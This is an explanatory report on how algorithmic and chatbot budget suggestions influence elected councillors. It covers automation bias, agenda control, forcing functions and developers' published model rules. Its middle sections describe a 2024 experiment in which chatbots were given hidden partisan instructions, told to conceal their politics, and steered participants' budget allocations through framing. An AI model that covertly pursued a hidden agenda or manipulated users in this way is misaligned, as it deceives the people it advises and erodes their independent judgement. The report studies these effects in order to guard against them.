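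Snow identifies five conditions that seemed to influence what officials did: how well they understood the tool, whether they saw value in it, whether they had a chance to modify it, how they regarded human judgement, and whether the tool's output matched their expectations. An official who relies on a tool when it confirms what she expected may be combining it sensibly with her experience or adhering to its advice selectively, and it would be hard to tell which from her own description.

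Interviews are also poor at detecting automation bias, because people who miss a problem do not know there was anything to report. The pilots whom Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. Similarly, a councillor could sincerely say she had weighed the program's figure for youth services when she had only read it.

Snow's findings still count against the idea that officials want to hand over their decisions. Most of those she interviewed said they used their own judgement, and they handled similar cases often enough to learn where a tool went wrong. Councillors vote on one budget a year, so they will get little of that practice.

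### Whether people and algorithms do better together

The case for hybrid decisions depends on a person and an algorithm correcting each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this assumption in a meta-analysis that pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. It compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI system.

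On average the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but statistically reliable 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If the better of the two averaged 70 points on a test, and scores typically varied by 10 points around that average, the combination would average about 68.

The average covers two opposite patterns, because combining people with an AI system improved the results where the people were better than the system and worsened them where the system was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad, while people who are worse at it than the system reject good advice and accept bad advice. That explanation would support Green's doubts about human oversight.

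However, a person and an algorithm together can do worse than the algorithm alone and still do better than the person alone, which may be all a council wants. The meta-analysis also does not establish whether the combinations did worse because people deferred too much or too little.

The findings apply best to the parts of a budget with a measurable result. If a program forecasts library visits better than councillors can, their corrections to its forecast will probably make it less accurate. Nobody can score the weights this way, so the comparison does not apply to them. Councils could therefore leave the forecasts largely alone and argue about the weights, but this is hard when a suggestion combines both in one figure.

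### Elected politicians and language models

None of the experiments on deference described here tested members of a parliament or council, but there is research on how politicians treat other kinds of evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The role of evidence in politics*, among studies showing that decision-makers give more weight to information that fits their existing beliefs, even when it consists of clear performance figures. For politicians with settled views about libraries or taxes, selective adherence is therefore a better guess than blind deference. Councillors who have never thought about a budget line have no prior belief that would lead them to question a bad figure.

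The aid in the simulator, the teachers' scores and the Kentucky checklist also differ from a large language model because they produced only a short message or a rating, which a person who disagreed could only ignore. A chatbot gives reasons, answers objections and will draft a different budget on request. Councillors might use these abilities to find the weak points in a suggestion, or they might trust the chatbot too much because it argues well. An experiment in which ordinary people played mayors and could consult a chatbot comes closer to budgeting, though it is more informative about steering people's choices than about deference.

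### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A convincing test would give sitting councillors a draft budget with planted faults. Half would receive a sound suggestion for the libraries, and the other half would receive one based on ten-year-old visitor numbers, with the current numbers in an annex. Every draft would also leave out a footbridge that the maintenance records describe as unsafe. Nobody would need to know the correct budget, because councillors who disagree about what libraries deserve can still agree that the visitor numbers are out of date.

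The most useful result would be how much more often councillors accept the sound figure than the faulty one. If 80 per cent accept the sound figure and 30 per cent the faulty one, their approval is a meaningful check. If the second number is instead 75 per cent, their approval is close to a formality, and the critics are right about that council.

The researchers should also vary the draft's stated author, as the Dutch study did. If councillors pass the same errors just as often when they believe the finance officer wrote it, the problem lies in how councils examine any draft, and removing the algorithm would not solve it. The researchers could test Albright's mechanism by telling some councillors that voters will see the recommendation and others that it is confidential. If the mechanism is right, politicians who fear blame will depart from a public recommendation less often than from a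 confidential one.

Such a study is feasible but would have to be large. Researchers would need about 200 councillors in each group, far more than one council has, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 10 and 20 per cent. Some councillors should also debate and vote together, because researchers cannot tell from individual answers whether an opposition member or a librarian at a hearing would have caught the mistake.

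A government could learn even more from real budgets, where votes have consequences for the people who cast them. It could give every town the same forecasts for a few years, then add suggested allocations in randomly chosen towns. Like Kentucky's law, this would separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of the prediction.

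## How a suggestion can shift a budget without being obeyed

A councillor can check every line of a suggested budget, reject it, and still vote differently because she saw it. Suppose she wants to give the libraries €200,000, the program suggests €150,000, and she settles on €175,000. She has refused the program's figure, but she has also moved halfway towards it. Researchers measure such movement as the weight of advice:

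weight of advice = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (advised figure − first figure)

Here it is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5.

Steering means influencing a decision through which options are presented, how they are framed or what order they appear in, whether or not the decision-maker defers to the suggestion. A suggestion can draw councillors' attention to some considerations and away from others, or leave out an option that most of them would have preferred. A test with planted errors, such as outdated visitor numbers, would not detect steering, because a suggestion can steer a council without containing any errors.

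### A chatbot that advised the mayor

The experiment closest to budgeting is in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 299 Americans online, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, and asked each to play a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and veterans' services. They chose these departments because American conservatives tend to want more money for safety and veterans, while liberals tend to want more for schools and welfare.

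Each participant entered a first allocation in percentages and sent it to a chatbot for comments. After at least three exchanges (the average was five), the participant entered a final allocation.

The chatbots all ran on GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI, with different hidden instructions. One was instructed to answer as a "radical right US Republican" who wanted more funding for safety and veterans, and another as a "radical left US Democrat" who wanted more for schools and welfare. Both were instructed not to mention their politics. A third answered as a neutral citizen. Nobody told the participants beforehand that their chatbot might be biased.

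The instructions also barred all three versions from giving exact percentages or numbers, so participants had no suggested allocation to obey. Any influence had to come through the conversation.

The table shows how far people moved after advice from the other side's chatbot, in percentage points of the total budget. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. The p-values compare each change with that of people from the same party who talked to the neutral chatbot.

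| Department | Democrats, conservative chatbot | p-value | Republicans, liberal chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | < 0.01 | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) | 0.03 |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | 0.08 | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) | 0.06 |
| Safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | 0.13 | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) | < 0.01 |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | < 0.01 | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) | 0.60 |

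Every average moved in the direction the chatbot favoured. The comparison with the neutral chatbot is the better test, because people may revise a first guess after any conversation. It gives good evidence of an effect on education in both parties, on veterans' services among Democrats and on safety among Republicans, but weaker evidence for the other changes. In a town with €900,000 to divide, a shift of 5.7 points would move about €51,000, roughly what the councillors in the earlier example moved from roads to libraries.

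In Fisher and colleagues' budget results, the largest changes in both parties came from the chatbot with opposing politics, possibly because a Democrat who already gives schools a large share, for example, has little room to add more. In their discussion, however, they write that people moved even further when the chatbot shared their politics.

These results do not fit well with selective adherence, which would lead partisans to dismiss advice from the other side. But the participants did not know the advice came from the other side, and they did not have to answer to voters. A politician who recognises an opponent's argument may resist it more.

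Some participants probably changed their minds because they heard good arguments. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so chance determined which arguments each participant heard, and a similar person with the other chatbot would probably have moved the other way. Nobody can say which of the two was misled, since a budget has no correct answer, but a council should still worry that a hidden instruction determined which way each participant moved.

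### Framing

Fisher and colleagues then used a later model, GPT-4, to classify the techniques the chatbots had used to persuade people. They found no statistically significant difference among the three versions (p = 0.07). All three relied mostly on appeals to values, appeals to authority, repetition and oversimplified claims about consequences.

The chatbots differed in framing, meaning which aspects of an issue they emphasised (p ≤ 0.001). The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about a more equitable society and its most vulnerable residents. Their persuasion techniques may also have differed slightly, since the p-value of 0.07 is close to the usual threshold. The researchers checked only 5 per cent of GPT-4's labels, and they did not check whether it had missed any persuasion techniques.

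Framing is hard to catch by checking facts because every statement can be true. In the town's example, the program suggested €500,000 of the €600,000 requested for roads and €150,000 of the €250,000 requested for libraries. The program could report this as a €100,000 cut to each request, which sounds even-handed. It could also report that roads would get 83 per cent of their request and libraries only 60 per cent, which sounds hard on libraries.

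Of the 188 people who talked to a partisan chatbot, about 54 per cent said afterwards that the AI models had been biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this group had moved any less than the others, so recognising the bias did not appear to protect them.

Noticing the bias may still help, since the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit and the people who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers asked about bias only at the end, and the question itself may have made people suspicious. Their published counts imply that about 15 per cent of those who used the neutral chatbot also called it biased, so some of the 54 per cent may have been guessing.

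### How far the chatbot results apply

The participants were members of the public playing a role, with no colleagues, officials or interest groups to argue with them. Politicians have thought longer about what they want to fund, so a short conversation may move them less. They might also use the same adviser all year, whereas Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of a few exchanges.

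The researchers had told two of the chatbots to take a side and hide it, so their experiment is better evidence of what a supplier could do on purpose than of what an ordinary chatbot does by accident. They cite earlier studies that found partisan leanings in ordinary models, but did not measure how far such leanings would move a budget.

The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether the neutral version was neutral. In another part of the study, participants asked the chatbots about obscure political topics. On topics that liberals usually support, such as zoning for apartment buildings, the neutral version unexpectedly moved members of both parties in the liberal direction. A model told to be neutral can evidently still influence people.

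GPT-3.5 is also much less capable than the models of 2026. A current model might argue more skilfully, or its developer might have trained it to present several sides. The 2024 figures show that a chatbot can steer people's budgets, but they are a poor guide to how strongly a current one would.

The effect will also depend on what politicians ask for. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 in public datasets. About 3.9 per cent had political content, and in most of those, users wanted information, a draft or help with a document. They seldom stated opinions. By contrast, 48 per cent of participants in the mayor experiment asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget.

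Zu did not measure whether the answers were slanted or changed anyone's mind, and councillors may not resemble chatbot users in general. But if councillors use chatbots in the same way, they will encounter a slant more often in a summary of the roads report than in an open argument for more roads. They may be less alert to it there, because a summary doesn't look like an attempt to persuade.

### Control of the menu

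A proposer can also move a budget without changing anyone's mind. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who puts a spending proposal to a vote. Voters cannot amend the proposal, and if they reject it, spending falls back to an amount fixed by law, such as last year's budget or zero. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the agenda setter and assume that he wants to spend as much as possible.

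Suppose five councillors must decide how much to spend on one service. Their ideal amounts, in thousands of euros, are 70, 90, 100, 120 and 130. They vote on a proposed amount, and if they reject it, the service gets 60. Each councillor votes for whichever of the two amounts is closer to her ideal, and for the proposal if they are equally close.

If councillors can propose any amount, the council will settle on 100, the amount the middle or "median" councillor wants. The three councillors who want 100 or less would defeat any higher amount, and the three who want 100 or more would defeat any lower one.

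With a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the setter can get 140. The halfway point between 60 and 140 is 100, so the three councillors who want at least 100 are no further from 140 than from 60, and they vote for it. A proposal of 141 would lose the median councillor and fail. In general, if the median councillor wants m and rejection means a lower amount s, the largest proposal that passes is

2m − s

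| Spending if the council rejects the proposal | Largest proposal that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 60 | 140 |
| 80 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 |

The worse the fallback, the more the setter can get. Romer and Rosenthal therefore concluded that voters may be better off if officials can spend a moderate amount without asking them, because voters then lose less by rejecting a larger proposal. For the same reason, they doubted that zero-base budgeting, which reviews each programme as if it had no existing budget, would reliably reduce spending. A legislature unwilling to let a service close might approve more than it wanted.

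A setter can steer while appearing to offer a choice. Suppose the councillors get a menu of 110, 125 and 140 and may still reject all three. They will choose 110, which beats 125 by three votes to two and beats both 140 and the fallback by four to one. This is the lowest option on the menu, but it is still 10 more than they would have chosen without the menu. A more ambitious setter could offer 140, 155 and 170, and get 140. Adding options therefore protects a council only if one of them is close to what the majority wants.

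If councillors can amend the proposal freely, the setter loses this power. One of them proposes 100, which beats 110 by three votes to two, and no other amount can beat 100.

Although a program can't want a large budget, the people who choose its goals and limits may. A limit chosen for innocent reasons can also narrow the menu. If the town has never spent more than €160,000 on its libraries, a program that learns from past budgets might offer €140,000, €150,000 and €160,000. The councillors in the hybrid example gave the libraries €200,000. If they had kept to this menu, even the most generous option would have given the libraries €40,000 less.

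Most councils can legally amend a draft budget, so a pure take-it-or-leave-it choice is rare. But councillors who are short of time and help may find this power difficult to use. The outcome is then closer to the model's prediction than one would expect from the council's rules.

The model still leaves out a lot of politics, and Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The 1978 version covers a single vote in which the setter knows everyone's preferences and nobody bargains. A council that expects to face the same proposer next year might reject a high proposal to discourage another.

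The example also assumes that councillors dislike overspending and underspending equally. If they disliked overspending twice as much as underspending, the largest proposal that could pass would be 120 instead of 140. The setter would still do better than under free amendment, but by half as much.

### The order of the votes

With several services to fund, the order of the votes can matter too. Romer and Rosenthal note that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three councillors must give spare money to roads, libraries or youth services, and rank them as follows.

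| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Roads | Libraries | Youth services |
| B | Libraries | Youth services | Roads |
| C | Youth services | Roads | Libraries |

Two of the three council members prefer roads to libraries, two prefer libraries to youth services, and two prefer youth services to roads. If the council votes on roads against libraries and then puts the winner against youth services, youth services get the money. If it starts with libraries against youth services and then puts the winner against roads, roads get the money. The option introduced last wins, as long as each member votes for the option she prefers in each round.

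A program that groups or ranks options for debate could therefore affect the result without favouring any service in its text. Experienced councillors might foresee the effect and vote tactically, but they would need to know their colleagues' preferences.

### How a forecast can steer

A system can change what people decide even if it recommends nothing. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* with 2,140 people in the United States, none recruited for professional experience. Some judged whether to release defendants before trial, and others judged whether the government should lend people money for home improvements. Both decisions require weighing risk against another goal, such as a defendant's liberty or help for poorer households.

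A program predicted how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again, or how likely each borrower was to default. It gave a percentage, rounded to the nearest ten, and did not suggest a decision.

A forecast can change a decision in two ways. It can change someone's estimate of the risk, which is its purpose, or it can make her care more about a risk of the same size. To separate these effects, Green and Chen asked some participants to estimate risks and others to make decisions, and showed the forecasts to only about half of each group. Nobody did both tasks, because asking people to estimate a risk could have made them more concerned about it. The researchers used the average estimate for each case to measure what the decision-makers believed.

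In the loans task, the forecasts lowered the average estimated risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, so participants should have rejected fewer applicants. But they rejected 23.1 per cent with the forecasts and 22.1 per cent without them. Green and Chen described the decisions with two equations:

without the forecast: ln(odds of rejection) = −4.15 + 0.60r

with the forecast: ln(odds of rejection) = −3.41 + 0.65r

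The odds are the chance of rejection divided by the chance of approval, and r is the estimated risk in tens of percentage points. For an applicant with an estimated risk of 30 per cent, r is 3, and the equations give an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection without the forecast and 18.8 per cent with it. People who saw a forecast were therefore about twice as likely to reject an applicant whom others considered equally risky.

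Green and Chen used simulations to measure the effect of this change. If the forecasts had improved people's estimates without making them more cautious, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9 per cent. Instead it was 23.2 per cent, and the extra caution cancelled the whole gain for borrowers.

In the bail task, the forecasts made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, so they detained fewer defendants with low estimated risks and more with high ones. This reduced detention overall but, in the simulations, widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants did not seem to realise that they were weighing risk differently. Those who had seen forecasts expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

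Some of the apparent change in caution in the loans result could be a difference in what the two groups believed about the risks. The people who estimated risks earned a bonus for accuracy, so they may have followed the forecasts more closely than the people who made decisions. If the decision-makers had largely ignored the forecasts, their rejection rate would have stayed about the same, as it did, without any new caution. They did not ignore the forecasts completely, because applicants whose estimated risk fell further also tended to get more favorable decisions.

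Professionals may also react less than online volunteers. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some reports, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal from home within two years.

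The researchers found only two cases in which caseworkers changed a decision because of a high score. The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores, but discounted middling scores and those that conflicted with their own view. When they disagreed with a score, they said the program relied too much on old records and lacked information about the family's circumstances.

A council also discusses its decisions in a group that knows the local circumstances, so these meetings resemble its work more than an online survey does. However, Eiermann and colleagues did not test whether the scores made caseworkers give risk more weight. People who do not notice such a change in themselves are unlikely to mention it in a meeting.

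If Green and Chen are right, using only predictive systems will not prevent them from steering decisions. A council flagged by France's early-warning system, for example, might worry more about its debt and become less willing to pay for a library. That change in priorities may be what the town needs, but a more accurate forecast does not by itself justify it.

### What changes when the adviser is an algorithm

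Politicians have always had advisers who frame issues and choose which options to present. Lobbyists bring the facts that help their clients, and finance officers decide which alternatives are worth costing. Romer and Rosenthal described agenda setting with human officials in mind. A program could even weaken an official's control over the options by costing some that he would have left out. Critics of algorithmic suggestions therefore have to explain what makes a program's influence different.

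One difference is that councillors may not know whose priorities a program follows. They know that the roads manager wants money for roads, and can discount his advice accordingly. Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which voters are unsure what the agenda setter wants, and included credible endorsements. A councillor with no time to study a proposal could learn something from the librarians' support for it, because she knows what librarians want. She would learn much less if the program's output described its allocation as balanced. But knowing an adviser's bias may not be enough, since noticing the bias had no visible benefit in the mayor experiment.

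A program can also advise many people at once. Suppose ten councillors consult ten different advisers, each of whom moves a councillor's figure for schools 5 points up or down at random. The changes partly cancel out, and the average shift across the council is typically about 1.6 points (5 divided by the square root of 10). If all ten consult the same slanted program, and it moves each figure 5 points in the same direction, the average shift is the full 5 points. The same slant could affect every town that buys the software. Human advisers can share a slant too, for instance if they trained at the same institutions, but a town can usually find someone who disagrees with them.

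Conversations with a chatbot are also easier to keep private than official advice. A finance officer's memo normally goes to the whole council, and the opposition can criticise its wording. A chatbot could describe the same budget to one councillor as an investment in safety and to another as a cut to schools. If they don't compare their conversations, they may argue about the budget without realising they were given different accounts of it.

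But a program is easier to test than a person. A town can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one detail and compare the answers. Fisher and colleagues gave their chatbots a questionnaire about political attitudes to check the hidden instructions. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76 per cent of the questions, the conservative one on 6 per cent and the liberal one on none.

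Such a test reveals opinions better than it reveals missing options. A tester won't notice that the program never offers the libraries €200,000 unless she thinks to look for that figure.

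## Which safeguards keep the politician's judgement independent

Safeguards can help a councillor catch mistakes in a suggestion or notice when it is drawing her away from her own priorities, but few do both well. For example, she might discover that the program used ten-year-old visitor numbers, have the finance officer correct them, and still give the libraries roughly the share the program proposed because she had stopped considering any other. Most of the evidence comes from people who aren't politicians, so it is more useful for choosing which safeguards to try than for predicting how well they would work in a council.

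### Writing down a first allocation

Before councillors see the program's suggestion, each of them can write down how she would divide the money. She then has a figure of her own to go back to, and anyone can calculate the weight of advice. Suppose a mayor first wants to give schools 20 per cent of the spare money, sees a suggestion of 30 per cent and settles on 26 per cent:

weight of advice = (26 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.6

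The measure doesn't work when her first figure equals the suggested one, because there is no distance to cover, and it is unreliable when the two are close.

The weight does not show whether she was right to move, since the program may have used enrolment figures she had not seen. She might also have changed her mind without the suggestion. If comparable mayors who took a second look without a suggestion moved from 20 to 22 per cent, the suggestion accounts for only 4 of her 6 points, and its weight falls to 0.4.

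Writing down an initial budget does not stop a chatbot from influencing the final one. Every participant in Fisher and colleagues' mayor experiment entered a first allocation, and the partisan chatbots still shifted their budgets. The shifts might have been larger without that step, but the experiment had no group that skipped it.

The main drawback is that people become attached to what they have written. A councillor who has announced 20 per cent may refuse to change it even when the program turns up a good reason to. If the council kept the first allocations sealed until after the vote, she could change her mind more easily, and residents could still see later who had changed their figures and by how much. Councillors also need the forecasts and the managers' requests before they write their first figures, or those figures will be guesses that they are right to abandon.

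### Several allocations with different priorities

In the town's example, the councillors saw only one suggestion. The program could have shown them three allocations, each with its priority stated. The table uses the logarithmic formula, which gives each service money in proportion to its weight.

| Stated priority | Weights (roads : libraries : youth) | Roads (€ thousand) | Libraries (€ thousand) | Youth services (€ thousand) |
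|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road repairs | 10 : 3 : 5 | 500 | 150 | 250 |
| Library opening hours | 8 : 5 : 5 | 400 | 250 | 250 |
| Young people | 8 : 4 : 6 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

The first row is the original suggestion, and the third is what the council would have voted for on its own. With all three rows, councillors can see that funding the libraries' full request would take €100,000 from roads, and that youth services could get more if libraries got less than they asked for.

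Whoever chooses the priorities still controls which options councillors see, as the agenda setter does in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Councillors may also favour the middle option because it looks moderate, and a supplier can make almost any allocation look moderate by adding a more extreme one.

A council can reduce both problems by letting each party group submit its own weights and having the program calculate a budget from each set. Nobody can read three complete drafts of several hundred pages in ten days, so the finance office could print only the lines on which the drafts differ. Councillors would need to remember that this list won't show a project that all the drafts may leave out, such as the footbridge.

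### Published weights and explanations

If the town publishes the program's weights, residents can check how they affect the allocation. For example, raising the weight on libraries from 3 to 4 in the road-repairs allocation would give libraries about €189,500, €39,500 more than before. About two-thirds of the increase would come from roads and the rest from youth services. A librarian who thinks 3 is too low can then argue for 4 and say how much the other services would lose.

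The town also needs to publish the assumptions behind the data, such as whether the program counts library visits as well as loans. Suppliers may resist because they regard these details as trade secrets. Publishing the weights can also make a budget harder to agree on. A chatbot has no explicit weights to publish, but the town can publish its question, any standing instructions and the chatbot's full answer.

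Publishing the weights probably protects a council mainly by helping other people object. A councillor who has read them may still be swayed by the suggestion, since recognising a chatbot's bias did not visibly protect people from it in the mayor experiment.

Explanations are easier to provide, because a program can attach a paragraph of reasons to every figure, but they are a weak safeguard. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), people who were only given explanations relied too much on an AI system's recommendations, compared with people whom the researchers pushed to think for themselves. That fits Green's doubts about explanations. A fluent explanation is easy to accept, and checking it can take as long as checking the figure.

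Explanations are still more useful when they give a councillor something specific to check. She can ask whether loans are the right measure if the program's stated reason for cutting library funding is that loans had fallen by a fifth, but a statement that the allocation "balances the needs of all residents" is too vague to check.

### Prompts that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts someone's quick reaction and makes her reason about a decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing. Doctors, for instance, may have to take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative illness before they accept a diagnosis. A forcing function for AI advice can require users to consider alternatives or explain why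 they accept or reject the recommendation.

The town's program could show a councillor the libraries' request and visitor numbers but hide its own figure until she had entered hers. Before she accepted the suggestion in full, it could prompt her to name one thing the data leave out. The prompt is meant to catch omissions such as the footbridge.

Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance compared with explanations alone. Their finding is the most direct experimental support for any of these safeguards. But the study tested whether people detect incorrect recommendations, so it does not show that a councillor who thinks harder about the libraries will resist a change in her priorities.

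People trusted and liked the systems less when they were made to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* adds that too much interruption can overload people and make them perform worse. If a budget has 60 lines and the prompt for each takes ten minutes, a councillor needs ten hours to answer them all. The finance office would have to reserve the prompts for a few lines, perhaps the largest and those that changed most since last year. Buçinca and colleagues do not settle how much forcing is right or when to use it.

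The same study also found that forcing functions helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking, more than they helped others. The councillors most likely to approve a suggestion unread may therefore gain least, and some will just type "agreed" when asked for their reasons. Committee members could read their reasons aloud, which would at least make an empty answer embarrassing.

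### A second model or an independent office

A second AI model can check the first one's work within minutes, but how much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of the factual errors in a draft budget. If their misses are unrelated, both will overlook only 4 per cent of the errors (0.2 × 0.2). If they were trained on similar data and tend to miss the same errors, both could overlook the same 20 per cent. People may have the same problem, since pairs made about as many errors as individuals in Skitka's flight simulator.

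Different models can also grade the same answers differently. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a test of how even-handedly chatbots treat political topics. It used Claude to grade the answers and, as a check, had OpenAI's GPT-5 also grade the answers to 250 of the prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4, so Anthropic's staff read the answers themselves. They found that GPT-5 had sometimes judged a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

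When two models disagree about a budget line, a council has good reason to have someone check it. Agreement is a weaker reason to skip the check, particularly on priorities, because both models may rest on the same assumptions about what a balanced budget looks like.

Unlike a second model, the staff of an independent fiscal office can ask departments for missing records, answer a councillor's questions in public, and refuse to endorse a figure. If they also estimate the cost of amendments, they can help a councillor who wants another €50,000 for libraries but can't get help from the finance office. The fiscal office should stick to forecasts, costs and arithmetic. If it published its own preferred allocation, councillors would face the same pressure to follow it as they would to follow a program's.

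Such an office needs salaries and guaranteed access to data, which a small town can't afford by itself, but several towns could share one. Its checks would be less independent than they looked if its staff used the same software as the towns.

### Training and the planted-error test

Training is a popular safeguard because it requires no changes to the software or the budget timetable, but it did not eliminate automation bias in the studies that Green cited.

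Practice with feedback may work better than a lecture on bias, especially for councillors, who see only one real budget a year. A finance office could take 40 suggestions from old budgets and plant a factual error in 10 of them, such as a wrong total or an outdated visitor count. A politician would then accept or reject each one, and find out afterwards which errors she had missed. Her results might look like this:

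| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Suggestions with a planted error | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| All suggestions | 35 | 5 | 40 |

The politician accepted 7 of the 10 flawed suggestions, even though she rejected 5 of the 40 suggestions overall. That override rate of 12.5 per cent looks like oversight, but it would be the same whether all 5 rejected suggestions were flawed or all 5 were sound. Agencies that report only how often their staff overrule an algorithm therefore reveal very little about whether the staff catch its mistakes.

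This politician probably did a little better than chance. Someone who rejected five suggestions at random would catch three or more of the errors only about 9 per cent of the time. But with only ten errors in the test, the share she would miss in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. To find out whether training had helped, the office would need to plant more errors or test more people.

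The office also has to keep planted errors out of real votes, so old budgets are safer than the current draft. People who know they are taking a test will probably look harder than they do in the last week before a deadline. Seeing many errors in a row could also make politicians too suspicious, since psychologists have found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The sound suggestions she rejected, two in this case, are therefore worth counting too. If that number rises sharply after training, she may have learned to distrust the program without learning to check it.

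The planted-error test works for facts and arithmetic because the correct answers are known. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on hybrid decisions, describes the simplest form of oversight as a person accepting or rejecting a machine's output. Its mathematical framework includes a ground truth, or correct answer, for each case. Budget priorities have no correct answer, so nobody can plant an error in them or mark a politician wrong for accepting them.

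Researchers can still measure how far a suggestion moves people's priorities. They could randomly show some politicians a suggestion of 30 per cent for schools and others a suggestion of 10 per cent. If all the politicians started at 20 per cent and the two groups ended at 26 and 14 per cent respectively, the suggestions would account for the 12-point gap. This would show that the suggestions had a strong influence, but not which group had the better budget.

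### What developers ask of their chatbots

The chatbot's own behaviour matters too, because a mayor who consults one at her desk may use none of the council's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish rules for their models' behaviour that cover political topics and users' independence.

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a new version of its rules for models in February 2025, OpenAI wrote that models should help users "make their own best decisions", avoid steering them with an agenda and be objective by default. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section in August 2026 on being clear about a model's capabilities and limits, and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification about premises would matter if a mayor asked a model how to divide the money "now that nobody uses the libraries".

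OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also changed some default behaviours, so the 2025 wording is a better guide to OpenAI's general aim than to its current rules.

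In the version of *Claude's Constitution* online in June 2026, Anthropic wants Claude by default to give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms and "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions". Where people lack a moral or factual consensus, Claude should try to represent several perspectives. Anthropic also wants it to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, partly because a model that talks to so many people could push them all towards the same views.

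The constitution also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis or deceptive framing, even when each statement is true. A program that described the town's suggestion only as an equal €100,000 cut for roads and libraries could break this rule.

Neither company guarantees that a town's budgeting program will be even-handed. A supplier that builds the program on one of these models can change some of the model's defaults. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguished fixed rules from defaults that developers or users could override. Anthropic lets businesses switch off balanced perspectives for purposes such as debate practice, but it does not let them use deceptive tactics that could harm users. It also lets Claude keep a supplier's instructions confidential, but Claude may not deny that they exist. A mayor should therefore ask the program whether it has any instructions about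 her budget, and then ask the supplier to show them.

Published rules also state only what the developer intends, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always follow them. In a 2025 test covering hundreds of political stances, Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Anthropic was grading its own product against its competitors', though it published the test so that others could repeat it. A town would learn more by running a similar test on its own budget questions.

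Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that Anthropic gives Claude the discretion of a professional without the accountability. A financial adviser who gives reckless advice can lose her licence or be sued, but a model has no licence. This is a good reason for the council not to treat a developer's rules as a substitute for its own checks.

### One recommendation or several options

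If the mayor asks a chatbot, "How should I split this money?", she is asking for its opinion, so a recommendation would not be unsolicited. Anthropic's rules allow Claude to keep its opinions to itself but discourage deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy. A chatbot could therefore recommend one allocation or set out several, provided it is frank about the facts. If the maintenance records describe the footbridge as unsafe, it should tell her so either way.

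A single recommendation suits a mayor who has little time. Opponents can also criticise it more easily than a list of the merits of three options, which doesn't commit the chatbot to any of them. A list can also hide a recommendation, if the chatbot describes one option more favourably than the others or puts it next to two bad ones.

The case for having the chatbot offer several budget splits is that any single split depends on how much weight each priority gets, and voters elected the mayor to decide that. If the chatbot gives her one figure for libraries, she may adjust it up or down without asking whose priorities it reflects.

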